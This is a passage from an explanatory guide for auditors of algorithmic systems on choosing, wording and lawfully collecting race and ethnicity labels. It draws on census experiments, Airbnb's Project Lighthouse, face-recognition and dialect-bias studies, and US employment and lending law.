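Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of White and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals for the whole city. Suppose the north of a city has 900 White and 100 Black residents, and the south has 100 White and 400 Black residents. Then D = ½ (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7. If everyone applies for a loan and the model approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, it approves 90% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants. This gap of 70 percentage points equals D. D is always the widest gap that a rule using only the neighbourhood can produce.

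Self-identification suits this audit because the lender wants to know which groups the refusals harm, and it can compare borrowers' answers with census tables for the same neighbourhoods. The answers would not show that the model also turned down the 100 White residents of the south for the same reason as their neighbours. The auditor should therefore record the racial make-up of each borrower's neighbourhood as well as the borrower's own label.

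### A face recogniser and a chatbot

A face recogniser works from pixels, so skin tone and lighting can affect it directly. For their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that predicted a person's gender from a photograph. They grouped the faces by skin type because racial labels are unstable and skin tone varies widely within a racial category. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

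The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to sunlight, has six types and distinguishes light skin more finely than dark. A newer scale by the sociologist Ellis Monk, which Google released in 2022, has ten shades and covers darker skin better. Both scales still depend on the rater's judgement, and a badly lit photograph can mislead any rater. In experiments, people have rated the same face as darker when it was shown with a Latino name, so an auditor should hide names from the raters.

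If the auditor used only self-identified race, averaging across all Black people could hide a high error rate for those with dark skin. But skin tone can't replace race here any more than it can in hiring. If police use the recogniser and it produces false matches, a court will want to know whether they harm Black people, and error rates by skin tone can't settle that because many dark-skinned people are South Asian. Hanna and colleagues welcome using skin tone to test vision systems, but warn against equating race with appearance.

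With a chatbot, the cue that triggers bias is often the way a person writes. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standardised American English. The models of the time matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The label that fits this risk is the dialect of each message, judged by someone who knows the dialect well. A self-identified label would miss much of the effect because many Black users write to a chatbot in standardised English, and some users who aren't Black write in African American English.

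For some language systems, though, the speaker's identity itself matters. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) gives the example of hate-speech detectors that discriminate because they ignore who is speaking. A word that is an insult from an outsider may be friendly between members of a group, and the text alone may not show which it is.

### Asking people or observing them

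The moral case for self-identification is that people should have a say in how an organisation describes them. Andrus and Villeneuve add that someone who answers a question at least knows the data exists, whereas a company can label people from their photographs without telling them. They expect self-reports to be the most accurate labels but also the least complete, because many people will not answer.

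Self-identification is also practical because employers' federal reports, New York's bias audits and the census tables all rely mainly on self-identified labels. The Office of Management and Budget kept its preference for self-report in the 2024 standard. An agency that relies on visual observation only has to record the minimum categories, which is sensible because an observer can rarely tell by sight whether someone is Vietnamese or Hmong.

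Some public commenters on the 2024 revision defended observation, arguing that it is not necessarily worse than self-identification but "measures a different concept", and can answer questions about discrimination that follows from perceived race. Others called such data inherently biased, and most comments on the subject leaned toward prohibiting collecting race by proxy. The charge of bias is fair if the auditor wants to learn how people identify. But in an audit of how landlords see people, the observers' bias is part of what the auditor wants to capture, provided that the observers see people much as landlords do.

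The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) supports the commenters who defended observation. It describes race as a construct based on visible characteristics, such as skin colour, that have acquired social meaning.

The survey evidence favours neither self-identification nor interviewer classification outright. In *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026) used a survey that began in 1979 with 12,686 Americans aged 14 to 22. It contains two self-identified measures of race, a record of how interviewers classified each person, and a default variable that most researchers probably use. Williams-Baron and Saperstein coded these measures in 29 ways and tested how well each version predicted wages, salaries, unemployment, depression and school discipline. The best measure varied by outcome and between men and women.

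The default variable never ranked first. Its designers had combined observation, the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames. They had also told interviewers to code Filipinos as Hispanic, the same mistake the recruiter made on reading Daniel Reyes's name. When Williams-Baron and Saperstein combined measures, the results suggested that observed race matters. This is only indirect evidence of discrimination, because a label can predict wages well even if employers never acted on it. The interviewers could also choose only Black, White or Other.

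### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

The home-rental platform Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse, an audit based on perceived race, in the United States in 2020 after guests complained that hosts had turned them away because of their skin colour. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* that Airbnb chose to measure perceived race because discrimination generally results from one person's perception of another.

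Airbnb sends guests' first names and profile photos to an outside partner, which assigns a perceived race to each pair, rather than asking guests to identify their own race. Encryption keeps Airbnb from retrieving the identifiable records and linking the labels to accounts. Airbnb also coarsens the booking data so that several guests share each combination of accepted and rejected requests, and changes some labels so that no group of guests with the same combination is all one race. In simulations, these changes to the data raised the smallest change the audit could detect by up to 20%, which Airbnb can offset with a larger sample.

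For 2021, Airbnb analysed a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests to calculate how often guests got the stay they tried to book, according to Fortune's *airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). The rate was 91.4% for guests perceived as Black, 93.4% for those perceived as Latino or Asian, and 94.1% for those perceived as White. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that by 2023 the rate had risen to 94.8% for guests perceived as Black and 96.2% for those perceived as White, which narrowed the gap from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

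The improvement looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. In 2021, 8.6% of attempts by guests perceived as Black failed, against 5.9% for guests perceived as White, so the failure rate was 46% higher for guests perceived as Black. In 2023 the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, so it was 37% higher. An auditor who looked only at the impact ratio would have seen no problem in either year, since it was already 0.97 in 2021.

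Airbnb credits several changes, including letting more guests use Instant Book, which requires no host approval, and making pending requests harder for hosts to overlook. Success rates rose for every group, and the update includes no comparison with unaffected guests, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

The labels also fit hosts' decisions imperfectly, because a host considering a request sees less than the partner who labelled the guest. Airbnb now shows hosts a guest's photo only after the booking is confirmed. Some of the gap in booking success may not depend on hosts' perception of race. Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and guests without reviews are less likely to succeed in booking. Self-identified labels might have helped separate these explanations, but Airbnb did not collect any.

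Few auditors could copy the project at this scale. Andrus and Villeneuve consider human labelling too expensive for most large datasets, but suitable for small, carefully labelled ones where discrimination probably depends on how others perceive a person's race or ethnicity.

### The objection to racial categories

Auditors usually store whichever racial label they choose in a table, as one value per person. Benthall and Haynes object to treating that value as a fact about the person, like height. They see race as a status that society assigns, and "Black" in the United States as a stigmatised one. On this view, a racial label records that someone placed a person in a category at a particular time and for a particular purpose.

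The dispute over bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, illustrates their point. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk more often than White people. The race labels came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office had classified people, he did not know. Researchers had spent years arguing about statistics based on these labels, which might have come from the defendants themselves, from older records or from an officer's judgement of their appearance.

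Hanna and colleagues also object that common fairness tests treat racial groups as interchangeable. A test that requires equal rates for all groups doesn't account for the history that produced the differences, and that history may not be the same for Black Americans as for Native Americans.

Benthall and Haynes think designers face a dilemma, because systems that ignore race will reproduce existing inequality, while using racial categories helps to entrench those categories. They propose letting software use data on appearance, class and national origin to find groups that live or socialise apart from each other, and then applying fairness corrections to those groups. Hanna and colleagues agree with much of this account of the problem but reject the proposed solution. They expect people to interpret the new groups as races anyway, and doubt that groups derived from housing patterns would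 make sense in criminal justice or employment. An employer would also struggle to use the groups to show compliance with a law that names race.

Nobody can show a disparity between racial groups without sorting people into them, and this is the simplest reply to the objection. Andrus and Villeneuve are wary of collecting more demographic data, but they describe how missing data did harm early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Federal health officials asked for patients' race, but state and local records often omitted it. These gaps largely hid the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people until the data improved. Hanna and colleagues also want to keep racial categories and to study how people construct them.

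The objection is stronger against building race into a model than against comparing the model's results by race afterwards. For an auditor, it mostly affects how to document the labels and describe the findings. Benthall and Haynes ask researchers to record who assigned each label, when, and under what circumstances. The findings should also describe what the system did. For example, "the screener forwarded fewer applicants whose names readers took to be Black" is better than "race lowered the chance of being forwarded," which makes the applicants' race sound like the cause.

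### Which label to collect

To choose a label, an auditor should ask what information about a person was available to the system, or to the people whose decisions it learned from, at the time of the decision.

- If the system uses circumstances such as address, income or schooling, ask people to identify themselves.
- If it responds to a cue such as a name, a face or a way of writing, have several observers label that cue without seeing anything else about the person.
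- If it might do both, or if it responds to a cue but the audit must also use legally required self-identified categories, collect both labels.

*Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012) found more complex patterns of advantage and disadvantage when the analysis included both self-identification and classification by others than when it used only one. *Making the Most of Multiple Measures* describes four ways to analyse such data, from testing a specific hypothesis to open-ended description. For many audits, a table like the one for the résumé screener will be enough.

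The people whose two labels disagree are the most informative, but there may be few of them. In the résumé example, only 20 White applicants had names that the panel read as Black, so their 20% selection rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. An auditor who expects so few should pool several months of applications before drawing conclusions from that group. The two labels should stay in separate columns so that an observer's guess never overwrites a person's own answer.

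If having observers label every applicant costs too much, the auditor can collect self-identified labels from all applicants and have observers label a random sample. An auditor who can afford only one kind of label should usually choose self-identification, because employers' federal reports and census tables use it. The audit report should then state that the test could have missed a penalty tied to names, faces or dialect.

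## Wording the question and its answer options

Small differences in the wording of a race and ethnicity question change people's answers. The main choice is between the two-question format, which asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, and the combined question, which lists Hispanic or Latino alongside the other categories. The combined question did better in very large Census Bureau experiments in 2010 and 2015, almost entirely because of how Hispanic people answered.

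### The 2010 experiment

During the 2010 census, the Census Bureau mailed experimental forms to 488,604 housing units in place of the ordinary one. *2010 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Alternative Questionnaire Experiment* (Compton, Bentley and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 versions. Four combined race and Hispanic origin into one question. The rest kept two questions, and most of those changed the examples, terms or layout. Between 78% and 81% of households returned each version, so the format made no real difference to whether people replied.

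Combining the questions on race and Hispanic origin into one reduced the share of people who left them unanswered. On the two-question forms, 4.1% to 5.4% of people had no answer on Hispanic origin and 3.5% to 5.7% had none on race, compared with about 1% on the combined forms. The share of people recorded as Some Other Race alone fell from between 5.6% and 7.1% to about 0.2%, and the share recorded as White alone fell by four to eight percentage points. The Hispanic share hardly changed, but the combined question no longer required Hispanic people to pick a race as well.

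About three months later, the Bureau telephoned one in five of the households that had replied and asked a longer series of questions about how people identified. With the standard two questions, 6.6% of people identified as White on the form or in the interview but not both, and the White total was 3.8 percentage points lower in the interview. These figures imply that about 5.2% of people dropped White and 1.4% added it. Many of those who dropped it were Hispanic people who identified only as Hispanic in the interview. On three of the four combined forms, fewer than 4% changed their answer about being White, and the White total changed by less than one percentage point.

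Compton and colleagues put "truth" in quotation marks when they describe the interview answers because nobody can measure race independently. The experiment also used only English forms, so it provides little evidence about people who would have needed a Spanish form.

### The 2015 test

The 2015 National Content Test went to about 1.2 million housing units, including some in Puerto Rico, and people could answer online, by telephone or on paper. Only 51.9% responded, according to *Research to Improve Race/Ethnicity Data* (Jones, 2017). The Bureau tested the two-question format against two combined questions. One had a blank line for details under each category, and the other had boxes for specific groups, such as Mexican or German, plus a blank line.

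Bentley and Jones (2017), who presented the results for the Bureau, reported that 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped the separate race question on paper, but only about 2% did online. The website prompted people once if they tried to skip a question, then let them continue. An auditor can add the same prompt to a web form with almost no effort. Even with the prompt, the combined question had fewer missing answers than the separate questions.

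About 70% of Hispanic respondents to the combined question marked only Hispanic. The Bureau reinterviewed about 75,000 cases to check whether people gave the same answers. Most groups were about equally consistent in every format, but Hispanic respondents were more consistent when given the combined question with detailed boxes. The proportions of non-Hispanic White, Black and Asian people barely depended on the format. If an applicant pool contains few Hispanic people, an auditor can choose either format without much effect on the results.

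### What Some Other Race does to an audit

The 2020 census used two questions again, and as a result 43.5% of Hispanic respondents reported no race or only Some Other Race. Jensen and Jones point out in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States* that about 50 million people marked Some Other Race, alone or with another race, making it the second-largest race group in the country. Nearly all of them were Hispanic.

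Suppose a company with 1,000 applicants asks the two questions and audits its screening system by race. The system forwards half of the 600 White and 200 Black applicants who are not Hispanic, but 60 of the 200 Hispanic applicants, or 30%. If the applicants answer as people did in 2020, 87 of the Hispanic applicants will have no usable race. For simplicity, suppose the other 113 all mark White.

| Format and group | Applicants | Forwarded | Selection rate |
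|---|---|---|---|
| Race question: White | 713 | 334 | 47% |
| Race question: Black | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Race question: Some Other Race or no answer | 87 | 26 | 30% |
| Combined question: White | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Combined question: Black | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Combined question: Hispanic or Latino | 200 | 60 | 30% |

If the auditor sets aside the 87 people as unknown, the lowest impact ratio in the race audit is 0.47 / 0.50, or 0.94, and the system appears fair. With the combined question, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.60.

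An auditor with two-question data can avoid this mistake by using the answers on Hispanic origin to form a Hispanic group. The missing race answers still matter if the auditor wants to compare how the system treats Black and White Hispanic applicants, because nearly half of the group would be left out.

The problem may be worse on an audit form than in the census, because many non-census forms leave out the "Some Other Race" option. A Mexican American applicant who does not identify with any listed race then has to pick a box that feels wrong or leave the question blank.

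### Whether a combined question hides Afro-Latinos

The most serious objection to the combined question is that people who are both Black and Latino will mark only Hispanic. The UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute's *Latino is Not a Race* (2024) ties race to physical appearance and ethnicity to origins and culture, and argues that blurring the two has contributed to undercounts of Black Latinos. In an audit, a Black Dominican applicant who marks only Hispanic will be in the same group as a White Cuban applicant who does the same. If a system penalises Black Latinos but not White Latinos, the group's average will understate the harm to Black Latinos.

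The government's two pieces of evidence on how Afro-Latino people answer a combined question seem to conflict. The Office of Management and Budget reports that in the 2015 test, estimates of the Afro-Latino population did not differ significantly between question formats, and were slightly higher with the combined question that had detailed boxes and write-in fields. In later interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants marked only Hispanic or Latino on a combined question, although they had marked both Hispanic and Black when they signed up.

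In *Cognitive Interview Evaluation of a Combined Race and Ethnicity Question*, Willson and Schoua-Glusberg (2024) describe 150 interviews in which people answered the question and then explained their answers. Only six had both Black and Hispanic backgrounds, and four of them marked only Hispanic. One had grown up in a Hispanic household and felt closest to that culture. Another, from Venezuela, knew he had African ancestry but thought Americans expected a person to claim one race.

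These findings are compatible because the interviews did not compare the combined question with the older two-question format. The interviews show that a combined question misses some Afro-Latinos, but the two-question format may miss just as many. Mathematica, a research company, cites figures in which a quarter of Hispanic respondents identified as having Afro-Latino origins, but only 8% marked Black on the standard race question.

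The Afro-Latino Coalition also disputes the 2015 result, objecting that the Bureau's tests did not oversample Afro-Latinos in the places where they are most numerous or follow up with people who failed to respond. The Bureau did oversample Black and Hispanic people in general, but it could still have missed a moderate loss in a small group. On this evidence, the undercount persists with two questions, and switching to a combined question probably does not make it much worse.

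An auditor who suspects that a system treats Black Latinos worse should add a question about "street race", the UCLA institute's term for the race that strangers would assume from a person's looks. Jensen and Jones cite research in which a similar question revealed health differences among Hispanic people that self-identification alone had missed. The question suits a system that analyzes faces, or one trained on the decisions of people who met the applicants. It would be less useful for a screening system that receives only names.

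### Instructions and terms

The 2024 federal standard uses the wording "What is your race and/or ethnicity? Select all that apply." The officials who drafted it wanted to add a note telling people they could report more than one group. This looked safe because, in the 2015 test, such a note combined with "mark all that apply" worked at least as well as the old "mark one or more" at getting people to report several groups.

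But the test had never separated the note from the instruction. When the government tested the note again, it caused a sizeable drop in the number of people who chose several answers, so OMB removed it. OMB doesn't explain the drop, but perhaps some people took "you may" to mean that one answer was normal and more were an exception. An auditor who adds a sentence meant to help people answer a tested question should test the new version too.

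Longer instructions are unlikely to fix a poor list of categories, because most of the people Willson and Schoua-Glusberg studied paid little attention to them and went straight to the boxes. Some did think about the purpose of the form. One woman with Black, White and Native American ancestry marked only Black because the other questions were about health and she wanted to keep it simple. She might answer differently on a job application, so an auditor should ask the question in the same place and with the same introduction for everyone.

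The name of the concept matters less, at least in English. In 2015 the Bureau tried "race or origin", "race or ethnicity" and a version that asked only which categories described the person, and all three worked about equally well. But in Spanish, some people took *categorías* to mean a ranking. An auditor who offers the form in several languages needs to test each translation with speakers of that language.

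### Examples, detailed boxes and write-ins

Examples beside a category help people decide whether it includes them, but can also discourage some from choosing it. In the 2010 experiment, adding examples for American Indian or Alaska Native led more people to report Central and South American Indian identities. When the Bureau removed some Asian nationalities from the examples, fewer people reported those nationalities.

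The detailed boxes in the 2024 standard have a similar effect. The boxes under White are all European, from English to Polish, and some Spanish-speaking interviewees who had considered marking White decided against it after seeing them. AfroLatin@ Forum's *Statement for the Congressional Hispanic Caucus Black History Month Afro-Latino Community Roundtable* makes a similar complaint about the Black category. The examples there include Nigeria, Haiti and Jamaica but no Latin American country, so a Black Colombian could reasonably conclude that the category is not meant for them.

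Detailed checkboxes let an auditor find a problem that affects, say, Vietnamese applicants but not Indian ones. In the 2015 test, the combined question with detailed checkboxes collected at least as much detail as the two-question format for every major group, but the version with only blank lines collected less from Hispanic people. Somebody also has to code the answers people write on blank lines.

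A long list of nationalities makes the question seem to be about family history. One woman who thought of herself simply as White began reciting her DNA test results and asked whether 0.6% African ancestry meant she should mark Black. The list confused some Black Americans, and others said they could not answer because they had no way of knowing which country their ancestors had been taken from. Willson and Schoua-Glusberg consider it awkward and potentially insensitive to ask them. An audit of hiring or lending usually needs data on how people identify today, and the standard categories alone are less likely to prompt an answer about distant ancestors.

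If the applicant pool is large enough to justify asking for detailed categories, their layout is a matter of convenience. The U.S. Census Bureau's *OMB Race and Ethnicity Cognitive Testing* (2024) compared two web designs in 100 interviews. One opened the detailed boxes below a category as soon as the person selected it, and the other showed them on the next page. People gave the same answers in both.

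### A Middle Eastern or North African box

When the 2015 test included a Middle Eastern or North African category, nearly 80% of the people who reported such an identity used it. Without the category, about 85% reported that identity under White. Among people from nearby regions, about 70% of Armenians still chose White and 94% of Somalis still chose Black when the category was available.

An auditor should include a Middle Eastern or North African box because nobody can identify the group later if its members have marked White. Counting them as White allows only an approximate comparison with older statistics, since some of them would have marked another category. A few will also miss the box out of habit. One Iranian man marked Asian, as he usually did, and noticed the new category only when the interviewer pointed it out.

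### The order of the boxes

OMB lets agencies choose the order of the categories because there is too little research to show which order is best. Commenters preferred alphabetical order as the least likely to look like favouritism, but that puts American Indian or Alaska Native first. Officials worried that people in a hurry would see the word "American" and tick that box.

Even a few such mistakes would ruin the results for a small group. Suppose 5 of 1,000 applicants are American Indian and 1% of the others tick the American Indian box by accident. About 15 people would then be in the group, two-thirds of them by mistake. The 2015 test avoided this problem by listing the categories by population size, and an auditor can do the same.

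In the two-question format, the question on Hispanic origin should come first. Earlier studies cited by the U.S. Census Bureau found that this order reduced both missing answers on Hispanic origin and the share of Hispanic people who chose "Other race".

### "Prefer not to say"

OMB does not allow federal agencies to offer a "prefer not to respond" box, because it wants the data to be as complete and consistent as possible. It adds that answering is nearly always voluntary, so people can decline by leaving the question blank.

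An audit that depends on voluntary answers should offer a "prefer not to answer" box. Many web forms do not let people continue past an empty field, and an applicant who has to choose something may pick a false answer or abandon the application. Even on a form that allows blanks, applicants may fear that an empty field will count against them. The box also separates people who refused from those who overlooked the question, and the auditor may need to treat the two groups differently.

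If the form offers an option to decline, some people who would otherwise have answered will choose it because it is easier. To limit this, the auditor can place the option at the end of the list, apart from the categories, and prompt once if someone leaves the whole question blank, as the Bureau did in 2015. The prompt should not appear when a person has already declined.

### Two model questions

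For most new audits in the United States, a combined question with the standard categories is the better choice.

> This question is optional. We use the answers to check whether our software treats groups of people differently.
>
> What is your race and/or ethnicity? Select all that apply.
>
> ☐ White  
> ☐ Hispanic or Latino  
> ☐ Black or African American (including Afro-Latino)  
> ☐ Asian  
> ☐ American Indian or Alaska Native (for example, Navajo or Maya)  
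> ☐ Middle Eastern or North African (for example, Iranian or Egyptian)  
> ☐ Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
>
> ☐ I prefer not to answer

The question has no "Some Other Race" box because hardly anyone chose that answer alone on the combined forms in 2010. The words "including Afro-Latino" are an addition to the federal wording, and an auditor should test them with a few people before relying on them.

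The two-question format is better if the auditor has to compare applicants with American Community Survey tables or add their answers to older records in the same format. It also suits an audit of differences among Hispanic people, if enough of them answer the second question.

> These questions are optional. We use the answers to check whether our software treats groups of people differently.
>
> 1\. Are you of Hispanic or Latino origin?
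>
> ☐ Yes  
> ☐ No  
> ☐ I prefer not to answer
>
> 2\. What is your race? Select all that apply. Please answer this question too if you are Hispanic or Latino.
>
> ☐ White  
> ☐ Black or African American  
> ☐ Asian  
> ☐ American Indian or Alaska Native  
> ☐ Middle Eastern or North African  
> ☐ Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander  
> ☐ Some Other Race
>
> ☐ I prefer not to answer

This version leaves out the census form's statement that Hispanic origins are not races. In the 2010 focus groups, many Hispanic participants felt that the statement prevented them from giving their race.

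The auditor should keep the same question format from one audit to the next. In the earlier example, switching from two questions to one would raise the White selection rate from 47% to 50% even if the system stayed the same. If a switch is unavoidable, the auditor can use factors published by federal statisticians to estimate how people who gave a certain answer in one format would answer in the other (English, Marlar and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the 2024 OMB Updates to Race and Ethnicity Standards*). The factors work for totals, but they can't be used to determine what a particular applicant would have marked.

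### Why American categories fail abroad

Both model questions are for the United States. Other countries use different racial and ethnic categories, so a company that uses the American list everywhere will merge groups that matter locally and offer options that mean little to the people answering.

The 2021 census of England and Wales asked for a person's "ethnic group" and allowed one answer. It had separate boxes for Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people, and for several mixed backgrounds, such as White and Black Caribbean, but no Hispanic box. Suppose a screening system in London forwards 60% of Indian applicants, 30% of Bangladeshi applicants and 45% of White applicants. If there are equal numbers of Indian and Bangladeshi applicants, the American category "Asian" has a selection rate of 45%, the same as the White rate, and an audit using that category would miss the lower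 rate for Bangladeshi applicants.

Brazil's census asks people to choose one "colour or race" from five options: *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (yellow, meaning East Asian descent) and *indígena* (indigenous). *Parda* was the largest group in 2022, with about 45% of the population, but the American list has no equivalent. Someone who identifies as *parda* might mark Black, White, both or neither. "Hispanic or Latino" would not help, because in Brazil it could describe nearly everyone or, if people take it to mean Spanish-speaking, almost no one.

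Canada's question looks more familiar but divides people differently. According to Jensen and Jones, since 1996 its census has listed groups such as White, South Asian, Chinese, Black, Filipino, Arab, Latin American and West Asian, and has used a separate question to identify indigenous people. The government uses the answers to identify members of a "visible minority", broadly anyone who is neither White nor indigenous. Canada counts both Iranians and Afghans as West Asian. The American standard counts Iranians as Middle Eastern or North African and Afghans as Asian, so an auditor who had collected only the American categories could not reconstruct Canada's West Asian group.

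An auditor working in several countries should audit each one separately, starting from its own census question where there is one. Australia, for example, stopped asking about race after its 1976 census and instead asks about ancestry, birthplace, language and Indigenous status. An audit there could use the same questions, but the auditor should report the results as differences by origin, not by race.

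## Asking lawfully and with real consent

An auditor can copy the census question almost word for word, but the law behind the census doesn't cover the audit. That law requires everyone who receives a US census form to answer it, and requires the Census Bureau to keep the answers confidential. A company cannot force job or loan applicants to give their race, and its promise of confidentiality is weaker than the Bureau's. Applicants also have more to fear from the question, because the company asking it is about to decide whether to hire them or lend them money.

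### What the law does for the census

Title 13 of the United States Code, which governs the census, sets fines of up to $100 for refusing to answer and up to $500 for a deliberately false answer. The government has not prosecuted anyone for refusing in decades, but the Census Bureau still tells people in its mailings that the law requires a response.

In return, the Bureau may use the answers only for statistics. An employee who reveals someone's answers can go to prison for up to five years. Tax and immigration officials cannot see individual answers, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the Bureau does not have to hand over raw census data even in a lawsuit. Congress can remove this protection, as it did during the Second World War. In 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area.

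A company can promise to use race answers only for statistics, and regulators can punish it for deception if it breaks the promise. But a court can order the company to produce the answers, and a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination will probably ask for them. The company should therefore promise only what it controls, such as which staff can see the answers and when it will delete them.

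Making the question compulsory would be a mistake, even where the law allows it. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* that even federal agencies are wary of mandatory race questions. Tax experts feared that adding one to the income tax form would deter some people from filing, even if the officials who choose whom to audit never saw the answers. A company could lose applicants in the same way.

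### What consent needs

People can only agree to a use of their data if they know what the use is. "To check whether our hiring software treats groups of people differently" is specific enough, but "to improve our services" is too vague because it could also cover advertising.

Data collected for one purpose is easily reused for another. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a tool that the US government built in 2019 from prisoners' criminal histories and demographic data. It was meant to predict reoffending and guide programmes to reduce it. In March 2020 the government told the Bureau of Prisons to use the tool to help decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

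The people and software making the decision should not see the answers, or even whether someone answered. US law on small-business loans is a useful model. Where feasible, the lender must prevent staff who decide on a loan application from seeing what the applicant said about race. If it can't, it must tell the applicant that those staff will have access.

Recruiters cannot hold a refusal against anyone if they cannot see who declined. But a company can still penalise refusal in smaller ways, such as by sending repeated reminders. Paying people to answer is also risky, because those who most need the money will find it hardest to refuse.

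Finally, people should be able to withdraw their answers later. This is harder to reconcile with an audit than the other conditions, because the people who withdraw may be the ones the system rejected. In the report's first example, the system forwarded 150 of 300 White applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose 25 of the 130 rejected Black applicants, angry about the result, withdraw their answers. The Black selection rate rises to 70 / 175, or 40%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.80, which meets the four-fifths threshold even though none of the system's decisions have changed.

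To prevent this, the auditor can calculate the totals after the system has made its decisions but before applicants hear the result. Anyone may withdraw before the totals are calculated. If someone withdraws later, their answer stays in the finished totals, but the auditor leaves it out of any new analysis. The finished totals identify nobody if the groups are large enough. The form has to explain this in advance.

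### Whether an applicant can refuse freely

European privacy regulators doubt that people can freely consent to a request from an employer. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings these regulators together, warned that employees may fear the consequences of saying no. It accepts employees' consent only where refusal has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who would rather not appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming.

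An audit question can meet this standard more easily than most requests from an employer, because the audit doesn't depend on any one person's answer. But applicants can't check what happens inside the company, and someone who has already lost a job because of race has good reason to doubt the small print. Andrus and Villeneuve also point out that people often hand over data out of resignation, because they need the service and see no reasonable alternative. For example, a loan applicant with rent due may agree to everything on the form.

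The timing of the question can make refusal easier. On the application form, a blank field makes the application look incomplete. After a rejection, applicants can refuse without fear, but they have little reason to help the company. The US housing department had demographic data only on people who received its disaster grants, not on everyone who applied, so it couldn't tell whether the application process favoured one group.

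For most audits, the best time to ask is just after the person submits the application and before anyone has decided on it. The company can state on the confirmation page that the application is complete and that the question is separate from it. Some people will close the page without reading it, so the company will get fewer answers, but those who answer will have felt less pressure. An online lender that decides within seconds can ask after making its decision but before showing the result, and tell the applicant that the answer can no longer affect the decision.

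### Asking job applicants in the United States

No general federal law forbids employers to ask applicants about race, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids them to base a hiring decision on it. A race question on the main application form can become evidence that they did. The EEOC, which enforces the act, has long advised employers to ask about race on a separate form.

Employers ask about race and ethnicity partly because of federal reporting rules. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to file a yearly report called the EEO-1. It gives the number of workers of each sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The report covers only employees, but employers have a reason to ask applicants too, because the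 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures direct them to keep records of how their hiring methods affect each group.

An auditor who promises that the question is voluntary should leave the label blank if someone declines to answer. The EEO-1 form is a poor model of consent because when employees decline to self-identify, the employer may still record their race based on employment records or appearance.

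On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports and the related record-keeping. According to the employment law firm Littler, its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that employers who see an imbalance in the numbers may discriminate to correct it, while those who see none may wrongly assume that they comply with the law. She also raised constitutional concerns and argued that the burden outweighs the benefit.

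A company-wide total can hide a problem in one job, so the warning about false reassurance is fair. That is a reason to measure more carefully, since ending the reports would leave the problem just as hidden. The warning about discrimination is a reason to keep labels away from the people who make hiring decisions.

The reporting duty remains until a final rule takes effect, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advises employers to keep offering voluntary self-identification. Ending the duty would not bar employers from asking. Some would still need the answers to comply with other laws, such as New York City's audit requirement or California's annual reports on pay by race and sex. For other employers, asking would become optional, and they would have to justify it to applicants and their own lawyers.

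### Asking borrowers

Lenders face much stricter limits. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally forbids them to ask about race, religion, national origin or sex when people apply for credit cards, car loans and most other non-mortgage credit. The ban was meant to prevent discrimination by keeping this information from lenders. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the resulting lack of data made it harder to identify lenders that break the law.

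Regulation B contains an exception for a self-test, a study that a lender designs specifically to check its own compliance with the Act. The study has to produce information that the lender's loan files do not already contain. A lender that asks about race for a self-test must tell applicants that

- they do not have to answer;
- the lender is asking in order to monitor its compliance with the Act;
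- federal law forbids it to discriminate on the basis of the answer or of a refusal to answer;
- it will record some of this information from appearance or surname if they decline, where that is the case.

The exception also addresses company lawyers' fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit. The results of a self-test are privileged if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, so regulators and borrowers generally cannot obtain them. The privilege does not cover the ordinary loan files.

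The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most mortgage lenders to ask applicants about race, ethnicity and sex, which the law forbids elsewhere, and to report the answers. Applicants may refuse to answer, but if they applied in person, the lender must then record a label based on appearance or surname, which is less accurate than the applicant's own answer.

### What changed after April 2025

US law has long prohibited some practices that disadvantage a group without good reason, even if nobody intended the disadvantage. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and most bias audits look for it. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows.

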